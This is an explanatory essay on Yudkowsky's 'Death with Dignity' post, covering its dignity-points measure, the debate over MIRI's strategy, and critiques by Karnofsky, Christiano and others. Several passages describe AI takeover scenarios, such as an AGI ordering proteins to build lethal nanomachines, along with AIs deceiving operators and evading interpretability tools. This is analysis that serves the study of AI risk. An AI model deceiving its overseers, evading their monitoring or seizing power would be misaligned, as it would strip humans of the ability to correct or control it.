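# Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post and the debate over dignity points

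## Where the post came from and how much of it was a joke

"MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" is an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, published on 1 April 2022 on LessWrong, the forum he founded for discussing rationality and AI. In it he writes that humanity will not make advanced AI safe, or even try very hard to, and will almost certainly die as a result. He proposes that people working on the problem stop counting on survival and aim instead for "dignity", which he defines, half seriously, as any improvement in the odds of survival, however poor those odds remain. Readers have argued about the essay ever since, and one of their first disputes was whether its April Fools' Day date meant it was a joke.

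The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, under another name, to speed up AI. He then came to think that machines much more intelligent than people might be dangerous, and from about 2005 the institute worked on that danger.

MIRI's leaders think the danger comes with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Alignment is the problem of making such a system pursue what its makers intend. Yudkowsky thinks that rewarding an AI for looking friendly in training will not make it friendly once its abilities have far outgrown that training, and that a powerful enough system with the wrong aims would kill everyone. People in the field call the probability they assign to that outcome, or a comparable catastrophe, their P(doom).

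### How gloomy MIRI already was

In 2014, eight years before the post, the *Financial Times* paraphrased Nate Soares, who later became MIRI's executive director, as putting the chance of building good enough safeguards into advanced AI at 5 per cent. Since Soares expects catastrophe without them, this implies a P(doom) of roughly 95 per cent.

Soares's estimate of the chance of success rose into double digits for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the cooperative mood and some key people's understanding impressed him. He later lowered it, partly because the politics had got worse and partly because he decided that those people understood less than he had thought. Yudkowsky's estimate changed too. In the April post, he recalls working himself into partial burnout during a period when survival looked about as likely as not.

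By the autumn of 2021 he was far below that. In early September he answered anonymous questions from invited guests in a chat room, under his own name, and MIRI (2021) published an edited transcript on 11 November, nearly five months before the April post. One guest began by asking how he would reassign researchers if he could dictate what they worked on. He replies that he doesn't know, that the situation looks "incredibly grim", and that he sees no way out through hard work alone. He can only hope for a miracle, by which he means a surprise that proves his picture of the world wrong in some helpful way. He then gives the core idea of the April post in one sentence. The way to prepare for a miracle is probably "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline" (the course of events his model treats as most likely), because people who are failing more competently are better placed to use a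 miracle if one turns up.

He explained why he was so gloomy in the rest of the chat. When a guest asked whether the main problem was technical or social, he said it was technical. He expected DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to build AGI first and somebody else to follow within a year. After about two years, he expected the technology to reach Facebook's laboratory, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies with stolen code. He thought nobody could, in the time available, align a system powerful enough to stop the latecomers.

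Someone then asked what dying with more dignity would look like in practice, and he suggested a few steps, though he wasn't sure anyone could take them. Security officials might persuade their foreign counterparts that stealing and running AGI code is as bad as a full nuclear launch. More laboratories might stop publishing, and those that reached AGI might agree not to race. He added that none of this would save anyone without technical progress on alignment.

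Before publication, Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, reminded Yudkowsky that such pessimism can be self-fulfilling, since people who think coordination is impossible won't attempt it. Yudkowsky included the warning in his preface and added that he thought some leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world.

Yudkowsky kept using the word "dignity", and the document *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity* collects passages from six MIRI conversations published between November 2021 and early March 2022. In most of them dignity is a scale for grading failure, which the April post later measured in dignity points. If an AI starts hiding behaviour that its operators would dislike, and they get scared and back off, humanity dies with what Yudkowsky calls unrealistic amounts of dignity. If they congratulate themselves on how well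 the AI has learned to behave, humanity dies with much less. Going ahead after the AI fails a test for such behaviour is less dignified than training on the test, and never having thought of a test is less dignified still.

### The sixth question

Yudkowsky ends the post by answering questions from an imaginary reader. In the sixth, the reader asks whether, given the date, all of this is just an April Fools' joke. He answers "Why, of course!" but takes it back in the next sentence, calling the post a preview of what he might need to say later if things really get that desperate, because it would be wrong to spring such news on people without warning.

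The reader is relieved and asks whether that is really true. Yudkowsky replies that only the reader can decide which mental world to live in, by working out what is true and considering nothing else. When the reader asks whether somebody could just tell them which world it is, he turns sarcastic. He says that many effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) think it bad practice to believe one person without averaging in everyone else, and that plenty of serious people will say AGI is thirty years off. He expects readers who find that persuasive to be happier, more productive and less disruptive if they go on believing it. The reader offers to keep a small probability that the gloomy view is right. Yudkowsky replies that he would rather they didn't, or that they used it only as a reason to stay out of gloomy people's way, after which the reader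 thanks him and leaves.

The April Fools' exchange, read in full, is hard to take as a confession that the post was a joke. Yudkowsky explains its purpose in the preceding answer, which responds to a reader who asks whether plain speech is unwise because it may drive fools to desperate acts. He replies that he had tried for some time to follow the rule of not panicking people, that it had worked no better than anything else, and that there were no plans left for a panic to disrupt. He would therefore speak plainly, but the people who might react badly, whom he casts as the antagonists of the story, should still have "an easy line of retreat". The April Fools' question follows at once, and the first three words of the answer give a reader who badly wants to dismiss the essay a way to do so.

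Earlier in the same series of questions, Yudkowsky argues at length against lying to people to keep them calm, and some LessWrong readers wondered whether the sixth answer was itself a lie. One wrote that they would count it as one if he really believed things were this desperate, unless he clarified. Others replied that a lie has to be meant to deceive, and that 1 April is an unusually good day for saying literally false things honestly. The counterargument was that someone who says "April Fools, the truth is actually this" claims to have stopped joking, so what they say next should be true.

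The rejoinder seems right, particularly since a number of readers could not tell whether MIRI was serious and asked in the comments. Still, "lie" is a harsh word for a falsehood with so many hints attached. Another commenter proposed "collusion," as when a guest praises a bad dinner because the cook would prefer to hear praise. That word fits better, though it means a writer who had just condemned paternalistic deception was helping some of his readers deceive themselves.

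### What MIRI would stand behind

One reader asked whether death with dignity was MIRI's policy. Rob Bensinger, who led MIRI's communications, replied in a long comment, noting at the top that Yudkowsky and Soares had endorsed it. He said the post contains two jokes, the title and the answer to the sixth question. In his view, the title is a joke because neither a high P(doom) nor a mental device for staying motivated is a strategy, and the sixth answer is a joke because Yudkowsky half pretends in it that the rest of the post was a joke. Bensinger rejected the line about a preview, saying Yudkowsky was describing how things already looked to him. The post's "0%" chances of survival are not literal, but Bensinger attributed them to Yudkowsky's usual colloquial style.

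He then went through what "MIRI's new strategy" might mean.

| Possible reading | Bensinger's answer |
|---|---|
| A plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by their say in decisions, thinks success very unlikely and will plan accordingly | True, and not wildly different from much of MIRI's past |
| Everyone on the research team puts the chance of success below about 5 per cent | False, going by a staff survey he had run a year earlier |
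| MIRI will require researchers to think in terms of death with dignity | False; MIRI dictates neither their P(doom) nor how they motivate themselves |
| MIRI has given up on reducing the risk | False |
| MIRI has made pessimism part of its identity and would refuse to update on good news | False |

Bensinger could only guess why Yudkowsky wrote the post when he did. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares had gone from very gloomy to even gloomier and had become less sure which concrete actions would help, so they had come to put more weight on getting the wider community to think clearly and talk candidly about the problem.

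Jeffrey Ladish, who disliked the framing and replied with *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), reached much the same conclusion about the joke. He had heard Yudkowsky say basically everything in the post on days other than April Fools' Day, and suspected that only the "MIRI announces" part was a joke. The earlier transcripts support both men's conclusions.

### The complaint about deniability

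Before Bensinger's clarification, one commenter had downvoted the post and argued that publishing it on April Fools' Day gave Yudkowsky plausible deniability for extreme claims with little support. The commenter also objected that the title announced a change of strategy, but the essay contained almost nothing about what MIRI would do differently, and that four people with MIRI ties, including Bensinger, had joined the discussion without clearing this up. Because MIRI depends on its supporters understanding what it is doing, the commenter wanted its leaders, Soares and Malo Bourgon, to explain independently of Yudkowsky how his recent writing related to the institute's actual plans.

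Bensinger's clarification helped but did not end the argument. One reader thanked him for it, but pointed out that if this was his best guess about what was and wasn't a joke, nobody should be surprised that others were confused. A fair number of people had found it plausible that MIRI had no coherent strategy for the moment.

Bensinger suspected a double standard. He wrote that high and low values of P(doom) are both factual claims about the world, and that AI optimists should face as much scrutiny as pessimists. He thought a stricter rule for alarming views would push people to censor themselves.

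That principle is hard to fault, since an estimate of 2 per cent needs defending as much as one of 98. But the reader answered that the complaint had always been that Yudkowsky announced a very extreme estimate without explaining how he had reached it or what had changed his mind. The critics had a point, because most of the reasoning MIRI had made public was in transcripts so long that Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, had summarised only one of them. Another commenter had seen a private draft in which Yudkowsky listed his arguments for doom, and thought it far more informative than the "opaque and confusing" post. Bensinger agreed that MIRI was overdue for a single statement of its strategy. A commenter who later defended the dignity framing on the Effective Altruism Forum conceded that Yudkowsky shouldn't have presented it as an April Fools' piece.

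The same reader also asked what other researchers were supposed to do, since Yudkowsky seemed to think that most approaches other than MIRI's would fail too, but wasn't telling them to quit or join MIRI. Some felt abandoned. Bensinger pointed back to the November transcript and added his own suggestions. People could try new approaches to alignment, especially ways of making AI systems easier to understand, work on resolving the field's big disagreements, or build teams good enough at running experiments to exploit a breakthrough if one came. He still thought alignment research was the most likely source of a crucial good surprise, though he acknowledged that Yudkowsky might disagree.

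The reader was satisfied that MIRI's plans were in flux rather than incoherent. Others continued to believe that the institute had given up, and a MIRI employee was still disputing this on LessWrong in 2023. The employee wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares saw no technical research agenda promising enough to work on themselves or to make MIRI's overriding priority, but that other researchers there were continuing with theirs. In the employee's view, critics would have had an arguable case if they had called MIRI adrift or said it didn't know what to do, but the claim that it had given up was definitely false.

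MIRI did announce a real change of strategy in January 2024. It set out three priorities, policy, communications and research, and expected the first two to outrank the third. Its policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. The communications work was mainly meant to support that goal, though MIRI also argued that being candid about the danger was a good default in itself.

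## What Yudkowsky argues: how to measure progress and how to behave when failure is likely

Yudkowsky's main argument in the April post doesn't depend on MIRI's plans. He is writing for anyone who works on a problem and expects to fail. It is easy to keep working when your work may decide the outcome. He thinks that here it almost certainly won't, since even an excellent project would only double humanity's chance of survival "from 0% to 0%". People who care only about the final result will then be tempted to give up or to believe in plans that can't work. So he suggests a different target that they can hit and that still makes survival more likely.

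### The logistic success curve

Yudkowsky pictures the situation as a logistic success curve, an S-shaped graph of the probability of success that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Its horizontal axis shows log odds. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the base-2 logarithm of the odds. An even chance has odds of 1 and log odds of 0. Moving one unit to the right, or one bit, doubles the odds.

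Yudkowsky gives no figure for humanity's present chance of survival, so this example assumes 0.01%, or odds of 1 to 9,999. Doubling those odds raises the chance to about 0.02%, while doubling the odds at 50% raises it to 66.7%. The second gain is more than 1,600 times the first in probability, but the two are equal in log odds, the units in which he measures dignity.

| Bits gained, starting from 0.01% | Chance of survival | Percentage points added by the latest bit |
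|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.32% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 9.3% | 4.4 |
| 14 | 62% | 17 |
| 17 | 93% | 6 |
| 20 | 99% | 0.9 |

The first bit looks worthless, but so would the fourteenth without the thirteen before it. Yudkowsky agrees that enough bits would mean humanity survives, but he doesn't expect that to happen. He thinks people will find a handful of projects worth a few bits in total, and that bad news will then make things look worse again.

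Small gains also leave people better placed to use a miracle if one comes. Yudkowsky's main example is Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks. At best, Yudkowsky thinks, Olah's methods will let somebody at DeepMind warn that a system might be planning to deceive its operators, and management will find reasonable-sounding grounds to carry on. That is still more dignified than having no warning, and if alignment turned out to be easier than he believes, people with such tools could take advantage of it. He cautions against counting on this, because when engineers are fundamentally wrong about rocketry, the rocket usually explodes sooner rather than landing on target with half the fuel unused.

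A commenter in another discussion of AI risk gave a good reason to use log odds rather than some other scale that makes small numbers look bigger. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of the research passes some threshold T, and our uncertainty about that quality follows a logistic distribution with mean m and spread s. The log odds of success (in natural logarithms) are then (m − T)/s, so work that raises m by a fixed amount adds the same log odds whatever the value of T.

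An optimist and a pessimist can therefore disagree completely about T and still agree about how much a project helps. In the commenter's example, a very successful project might cut the commenter's estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Each change is worth slightly more than one bit, although the first sounds far bigger. This result depends on the logistic shape. With a bell curve, which has thinner tails, the same research would earn more bits the further the field was from the threshold.

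Another reader doubted that the unit was useful, because they had never seen anyone estimate the chance of success rigorously enough for the arithmetic to matter. The reply was that people can often judge how much one piece of evidence should multiply the odds without settling everything else they believe. That seems fair, though it makes dignity points a way to compare projects, and nobody has a way to count the points.

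"Death with dignity" usually describes a patient who stops fighting a terminal illness, so the post's imaginary reader first asks whether Yudkowsky means giving up. He replies "Don't be ridiculous" and asks how that would increase the log odds. He also doesn't ask anyone to stop regretting the loss. He does allow for rest. He had pushed himself towards burnout while the odds looked about even, because effort changes the probability of survival most at those odds, and he now tries a little less hard. This suggests that he still cares about the probability of survival and uses bits of log odds to keep himself going, rather than valuing every bit equally. He said more or less the same when readers questioned the arithmetic.

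### Staying in the likely world

Yudkowsky draws several rules of conduct from this. For most of them he gives a quick reason, that breaking the rule would be undignified, and a slower one based on expected utility, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

Yudkowsky's first rule is not to act as if a doomed scheme will work. He argues that in the worlds where humanity survives, people kept working within an awful situation until their model of it turned out to be wrong in a way that helped, and they had the resources and sanity to use the opportunity. That surprise is unlikely to be the particular one that somebody's scheme required. This is his main answer to the argument that if a scheme can't work, everyone dies anyway, so its supporters lose nothing by assuming that it can.

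He also thinks that people never stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they decide that they're doomed if it's true, so they may as well assume it isn't. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of 0.032%. He writes that if there were a sound argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, you could use it only once, and people who reason this way don't keep track of how many times they've used it.

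One commenter compared this to someone who decides early in life to build a time machine. The prospects look worse every year, but the prize is so large that the person feels unable to give up, and every plan has to assume that time travel is possible. If this person had settled for flying cars, the plans could at least have started from the world as it is.

Yudkowsky also discounts optimism heavily. If a scheme for aligning AI seems to him certain to work in theory, he gives it perhaps a 50% chance in practice. If it seems to have a 40% chance, he gives it no chance. He defends this by comparing alignment to rocket prototyping and computer security, where untested designs meet forces that nobody planned for. The comparison supports a discount, but it doesn't establish one this steep. He adds that desperate schemes usually do harm, since they take resources from more realistic work and their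 inventors have already learned to dismiss objections.

One reader raised a respectable version of the reasoning Yudkowsky attacks. If your model may be wrong, it can make sense to work on projects that would help if success is much likelier than you think, because effort raises the chance of success more when that chance is neither very low nor very high. Suppose you are 90% sure that humanity's chance is 0.01% and give 10% to its being 30%. Adding one bit only in the hopeful case raises 30% to about 46%, which adds 1.6 percentage points to the overall chance once weighted by the 10%. Adding one bit only in the grim case adds 0.009 percentage points. The hopeful project therefore adds nearly 180 times as much probability of success, but it would score only a ninth as much as the grim one if bits were averaged over the two cases.

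Yudkowsky's rule still holds, but in a narrower form than he gives it. Spending money on a 10% possibility is reasonable, but it is a mistake to then make the next decision as if the possibility were a fact.

### Panic, lies and bank robbery

Yudkowsky tells readers not to run through the streets wailing about doom, and to break down in private or with a trusted friend if they need to. He argues that public panic leads onlookers to associate belief in the danger with people who can't control themselves, which would hurt everyone's position if an unexpected hope appeared.

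Yudkowsky also insists that nobody should lie to keep spirits up. The imaginary reader suggests that soothing lies would keep the public out of the way and bring in money from supporters who overestimated the chance of survival. Yudkowsky replies that if good people lie, others can't learn anything from what they say, and they can no longer coordinate, even with each other. A late chance to survive would probably require many people to believe something surprising and act on it quickly, and they would have little reason to believe somebody who had been deceiving them for years.

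Yudkowsky uses bank robbery to explain why clever arguments for breaking rules so often go wrong. When asked whether they should rob a bank and give the money to the poor, some people think unprompted of the chance of getting caught, the cost of insuring banks, the damage to their cause's reputation, and life in a society where nobody can trust anybody. Other people consider only the benefit to the poor. When they hear about the other effects, they mistake them for an objection to judging acts by their consequences, even though those effects are consequences too. Yudkowsky thinks people of the second sort should stop calculating expected utility altogether and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong. Otherwise, he thinks, they end up like film villains whose grand plans the audience can see will fail.

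He had defended firm rules in an earlier essay, *Ethical Injunctions*, where he argued that you should never murder an innocent person who has helped you, even if it's the right thing to do, because it is far more likely that you have made a mistake. As an invented example, suppose that breaking a serious rule is right in 10 cases out of 10,000, and that you always recognise those 10 but also mistakenly think it is right in 1% of the others. You will feel justified about 110 times and be right in only 10 of those cases.

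In the April post, Yudkowsky also argues against abandoning your ethics for a plan that will fail anyway, though he allows that somebody could perhaps make a case for it if it really would save the world. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he writes, and he concludes that he is a relatively safe person to be near while the world is ending. He admits that somebody with no idea what was coming would be safer still, and he declines to promise to play nice. This commitment is weaker than the injunction against murder because it rests on his belief that no extreme, unethical act would in fact save the world. A person who came to believe otherwise would lose that reason for restraint.

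One commenter disagreed, or at least thought the bar for breaking ethical rules should be much lower. The commenter argued that results matter and effort doesn't, so people should break ethical rules even for a one-in-100,000 gain in the chance of success. To buy time for a miracle, the commenter suggested measures including propaganda, halting the supply of computer chips indefinitely, and deliberately setting chip technology back a few years. The commenter also imagined pairs of researchers with free access to methamphetamine and LSD, in which one researcher would control an electrode in the other's pleasure centres.

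Yudkowsky asked a commenter how likely it was that the plans to buy time would work, and that the world would survive if it gained three or six more years. The commenter wasn't well calibrated on probabilities below 1% but agreed that the odds were low. Yudkowsky replied that the plan was then to do the bad thing and almost certainly die anyway, even if it succeeded in buying time. He advised the commenter to step back and not damage the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for the first signs of a miracle.

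The small size of the gain isn't enough to support this reply. If humanity's chance is 0.01%, an extra 0.001% raises it by a tenth, which is a gain of about 0.14 bits by Yudkowsky's own measure. His case depends on whether the effect is a gain at all. Another commenter pointed out that most people can't judge effects this small and often get the sign wrong. If a campaign of deception had some chance of delaying disaster but also made governments and laboratories distrust everyone who warned about AI, it could easily reduce humanity's remaining chance by more than a tenth. It is hard to see how anyone could rule that out to within one part in 100,000.

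Yudkowsky doesn't object to all long shots. He said he was much more cheerful about desperate plans that don't explode when they fail. When a reader proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce more scientific geniuses, he said it sounded dignified to him, and he favoured starting on human enhancement even though he didn't think there was time for it. Some items on the commenter's list, such as an agreement among AI developers not to race, didn't require breaking ethical rules. MIRI itself has campaigned openly since 2024 for an international halt.

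### Does the measure hold up?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already proposed maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome, a rule he calls "maxipok", and a reader asked what Yudkowsky's logarithms added to it. When gains are certain, log odds and probability rank projects in the same order, because log odds rise whenever probability rises. Another commenter read the post as maxipok with some warnings: the chance is already very low, most plans that seem to offer a small chance of success are fake, and the useful projects are often ones that would help some later, unforeseen plan to work.

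The two measures can favour different choices under uncertainty. A different commenter asked readers to compare a sure 0.5% chance of survival with an even gamble between 0.1% and 1%. The gamble gives an overall chance of 0.55%, so anyone who wants to survive should take it. But its two results have log odds of about −9.96 and −6.63 bits, which average −8.30, equivalent to a 0.32% chance. The sure 0.5% has higher log odds, at −7.64 bits, so someone who maximised average dignity would turn the gamble down and accept a lower chance of survival.

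That violates John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version of expected-utility theory. If the only outcomes are survival and extinction, the theory ranks gambles by the total probability of survival, however many steps it takes to find out. *On expected utility, part 2* gives an example that helps explain why the number of steps shouldn't matter. Suppose you can save one life for certain, but would rather flip a coin that saves five on heads and nobody on tails. Suppose also that if it landed heads, you would trade those five for another flip, which saves fifteen or nobody. Together, these choices give you one chance in four of saving fifteen. You should therefore prefer that chance to the one certain life from the start, even though it will probably fail.

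If dignity is measured by average log odds, learning more can lower it. Imagine that humanity's chance is 0.55% and that a test would reveal whether the true figure is 0.1% or 1%. The test doesn't change humanity's chance by itself, but it lowers the average log odds by about 0.8 bits. Someone maximising average dignity would therefore refuse the test unless knowing the answer helped enough to make up the loss, which is a strange result given the essay's advice to face reality. The loss occurs because log odds are concave below 50%, meaning the curve bends downwards and spreading out the possibilities lowers the average. (The commenter wrote "convex", but the calculation is right.) Above 50% the effect reverses, and the same person would be too willing to gamble.

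None of this happens if you work out the overall probability of survival before taking its logarithm. The gamble then counts as a 0.55% chance of survival and comes out ahead. The commenter allowed that this form of the measure could make sense for policies chosen at a single moment, but it would then be equivalent to maximising the chance of success. Someone else observed that a unit of measurement needn't be a unit of value, just as people count their wealth in dollars without thinking that every dollar matters equally.

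Yudkowsky defended the logarithms by comparing them to betting a fraction of one's bankroll. A gambler who stakes everything on a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the money and a 49% chance of bankruptcy has a positive average return, but only about a 0.12% chance of having any money left after ten such bets in a row. Under the Kelly criterion, which maximises the bankroll's long-run growth rate, the gambler would stake 2% each time. Yudkowsky thinks playing for log odds makes sense for similar reasons if you expect more chances to improve them, don't expect chances to add a lump sum of probability, and may eventually reach the point where further gains matter less.

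The commenter answered that the estimate should already include foreseeable gains. A consistent reasoner's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so someone who expected ten more bits should raise their estimate now. This is correct about forecasts, but it is a weaker objection to dignity points than it seems. A dignity point measures the difference between a world with a project and one without it, and an estimate of 0.01% may already be based on people carrying out the project. The commenter also conceded that a forecaster who reasoned from concrete causes might not make the adjustment.

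Yudkowsky then wrote that you play for the absolute probability of survival in the long term but chase dignity in the short term. Dignity here means log-odds improvements that add up, at least until you are out of the bottom of the curve. The commenter found this clarifying and thought it belonged in the post. Under this distinction, dignity is something like the points that programmers give a game-playing AI for clearing a level when they want it to finish the game.

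Whether the short-term habit serves the long-term goal depends on how many chances are left. One strategy is to choose projects that reliably double the odds of survival, and another is to choose riskier projects that are equally likely to multiply the odds by five or halve them. The reliable projects gain more bits on average. Starting again from a 0.01% chance of survival, they raise it to 99% over twenty rounds, compared with about 50% for the risky projects. Over five rounds, however, the reliable projects raise it to only 0.32%, while the risky ones raise it to 1.3% on average. A commenter on *Money wants to be linear, but wants even more to be algorithmic*, a post about betting rules, raised the same problem and thought that Kelly betting should give way to ordinary maximisation as the number of remaining rounds falls to one.

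This is awkward for Yudkowsky, because he expects only a few more bits before the end. If he is right, the bankroll argument favours risky projects over steady ones, and the case for caution depends on his other claim, that people badly misjudge which risky projects would help.

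## Whether humanity's chances are as low as he says

The discussion so far has taken Yudkowsky's pessimism as given. In the April post, he supports it with three claims about what will happen, which he asserts more than he argues for.

Yudkowsky thinks no existing approach to alignment will work in time. He says MIRI has failed and knows it, and he gives the schemes of Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher, no chance of working before DeepMind destroys the world. If Olah's work produced a warning sign, he expects that managers would explain it away, because nobody would be certain the system meant harm and competitors would be close behind, and that the sign would soon disappear. He also thinks restraint by the more careful companies would achieve little. If DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, he expects Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

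If Yudkowsky is right, nobody will learn to align AI in time, and the people who could build it won't all stop. His critics have argued mostly about whether alignment can be solved in time, while he and MIRI have put more and more of their effort into getting developers to stop.

### The reasons he gave in June

Yudkowsky published a much fuller case for his pessimism in June 2022, in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". He had failed several times to organise the arguments well, and he wrote that a badly organised list seemed slightly more dignified than nothing. His standard for success is low. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks alignment is possible, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable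 than any human) in six months. But they don't have the textbook, and he thinks their first serious mistake will kill them.

He starts from what such a system could do. In his example, it emails DNA sequences to companies that send back proteins, persuades or bribes someone to mix them, and uses the result to build microscopic machines that kill everyone at once. Engineers normally learn by failing and trying again, but they couldn't do that here because everyone would be dead.

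He argues that refusing to build the system only delays the danger unless progress in both chips and software stops worldwide. Since others would soon catch up, the leading developer would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop them. His usual example is burning every GPU, the type of chip that AI runs on, though he says he doesn't advocate it. He thinks any AI capable of such an act would also be powerful enough to be dangerous.

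Yudkowsky uses evolution to argue that good behaviour learned in training wouldn't last in a more powerful system. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but once humans were clever enough, they invented contraception. He thinks AI training will have a similar result, because a system can correct a mistaken belief whenever a prediction fails but has no comparable way to correct a mistaken goal.

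Better tools for reading an AI's thoughts wouldn't be enough either. If developers train a system until the tool stops finding bad thoughts, they are partly selecting for bad thoughts that the tool can't find. If they don't train against the tool, they learn that this system is dangerous but not how to build a safe one.

The last point is hard to dispute. The argument from evolution is weaker because it rests on a single case, and Yudkowsky must be very confident in it to move from "this will probably go wrong" to "this will almost certainly go wrong".

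### Karnofsky's case for luck

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out the opposing view in "Success without dignity" (2023). He imagines a future with minimal dignity, in which the groups worried about AI takeover hardly grow in size or influence and their research produces no great surprises. Even then, he puts the chance of avoiding a takeover above 10%.

He divides the problem into two stages. In the first, developers have to align systems with roughly human abilities, which he thinks could be extremely hard or trivial. The difficulty depends partly on how accurately people reward the AI during training, and on whether they approve each step it takes or only the final outcome. It also depends on whether capable AIs tend to develop ambitious goals. An AI that has learned from vast amounts of human writing may find "do what my supervisor is hoping for"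 a natural idea, and a little training may be enough to make it act on that idea.

The leading models of the time had learned mostly by predicting text, with a small amount of reinforcement learning (training by reward) at the end. Karnofsky found this encouraging but guessed that the situation would get worse, and it did as laboratories came to rely far more on reinforcement learning to train models for reasoning and long tasks. His case also rests on precautions that might work without any new insight, such as training AIs to find evidence that other AIs are dangerous.

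In the second stage, somebody has safe human-level AI, but other people can still build unsafe AI. Copies of the safe system could work on alignment, look for signs of danger and help enforce standards. They might find a cheap alignment method that everyone adopts, or demonstrate the danger in a way alarming enough to make governments act. They might also become so good at fixing security holes that people could contain even very capable AIs.

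Karnofsky lists three objections:

- AI might race past human abilities before anyone has aligned a human-level system.
- An AI might not be able to reach human-level ability without also acquiring ambitious, harmful aims.
- A few dangerous AIs might cause a catastrophe even if safe ones greatly outnumbered them.

He thinks each of the three is plausible but less than 50% likely. Even if each had a 50% chance and any one of them would be fatal, humanity would escape all three one time in eight if they were independent, and more often if they tended to occur together. So a survival chance above 10% doesn't require much optimism about any of them, although this arithmetic leaves out everything else that could go wrong.

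Karnofsky is less convincing on the burden of proof. He thinks we should assume by default that humanity gets lucky, because an AI takeover is a fairly specific event and he has heard no conclusive argument for it. But Yudkowsky describes alignment as hitting a small target in an unfamiliar field, which would make survival the specific event. Karnofsky isn't very sure of his position, and could imagine being about 70% confident of Soares's gloomier view if he had thought about it a lot more.

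The disagreement matters for choosing what to work on. If humanity's chance is 10%, doubling the odds raises it to about 18%, a gain more than 800 times as large as doubling the odds would bring at 0.01%. Karnofsky says that people who expect to need a miracle often conclude that almost nothing matters except buying time and finding brilliant people with unexpected ideas. He thinks humanity isn't at the bottom of the success curve, so many ordinary things help, including computer security, monitoring, clear communication and a good reputation with regulators. He suspects that the other view is convenient for people who dislike such work. Yudkowsky also gives credit for anything that raises the odds, so the two disagree more about how much an effort is likely to help than about what counts as help.

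### What people can learn before the critical try

Later in June 2022, Christiano answered "AGI Ruin" in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* and accepted much of it. He agrees that AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that no current plan is very likely to work without a lot of revision. He also agrees that people who think things look doomed should try to maximise the log odds of success instead of making a convenient assumption that gives them hope. He objects mainly to Yudkowsky's confidence.

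Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first try that matters, but he thinks they can learn from failures before then. Researchers can produce alignment failures on a small scale, including AIs that deceive their trainers, and experiment on them. But a company can build a valuable product without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to do this work before pushing ahead. He therefore thinks the lack of second chances makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

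Christiano also expects AI to improve gradually, with systems that can help with research arriving well before systems that can overpower everyone. By the time AI can double the pace of AI research, he thinks it should be speeding up alignment research too. Yudkowsky argues that people couldn't check the work of a much smarter system. Christiano replies that in almost every field, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. That seems truer of a mathematical proof than of an alignment method whose flaws might appear only in a system too dangerous to test.

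Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than evolution, because developers can shape training deliberately. He expects that carefully breeding humans to be friendly and to accept correction would have worked, at least across the present range of human behaviour, but he thinks the method might break down far beyond human abilities. This weakens the inference from humans' use of contraception to near-certain disaster, though it doesn't show that alignment is easy.

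*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) traces the dispute mainly to how suddenly AI will improve and whether people can align systems built with current methods. It also covers their disagreement about how to debate, including Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky rarely engages with the strongest proposals. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano estimated that the risk from AI reduces the future's expected value by about 10%. He acknowledged that this was lower than the figure many people worried about AI would give.

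### How much weight one pessimist should get

Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky any more than to other intelligent people who have spent a long time on AI risk. Most readers can't settle the arguments about humanity's chances themselves, so they are tempted to rely on whoever has thought about the subject longest.

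Garfinkel's evidence is a list of Yudkowsky's past forecasts. In 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to cause extinction unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he apparently thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement making the decisive breakthrough with little computing power. Progress since then has required enormous amounts of computing power and data.

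Garfinkel acknowledges that he picked bad forecasts and that a complete list would look better. His examples therefore don't measure Yudkowsky's overall record, but they show that Yudkowsky has been very confident and wrong about closely related questions. A commenter on *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022), a short advice post written two weeks after the April essay, said Yudkowsky might be a dramatic outlier even among researchers close to his own community. The commenter saw no reason why learning that one expert was extremely pessimistic should shift a sensible average of expert opinion sharply towards doom. But they added that a 10% risk, or even a far smaller one, would be ample cause for concern.

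Even MIRI's researchers disagreed about the odds. The May 2021 staff survey that Bensinger cited in his clarification drew five answers: 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. According to Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), these were estimates of how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended, which is a broader category than extinction.

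One respondent pointed out that this could include a future that is far better than the present but could have been better still. Another answered 50% but said their figure on the most plausible narrow reading would be more like 15%. The MIRI answers are therefore probably too high if read as chances of extinction. Also, only five of the 17 people he asked at MIRI replied.

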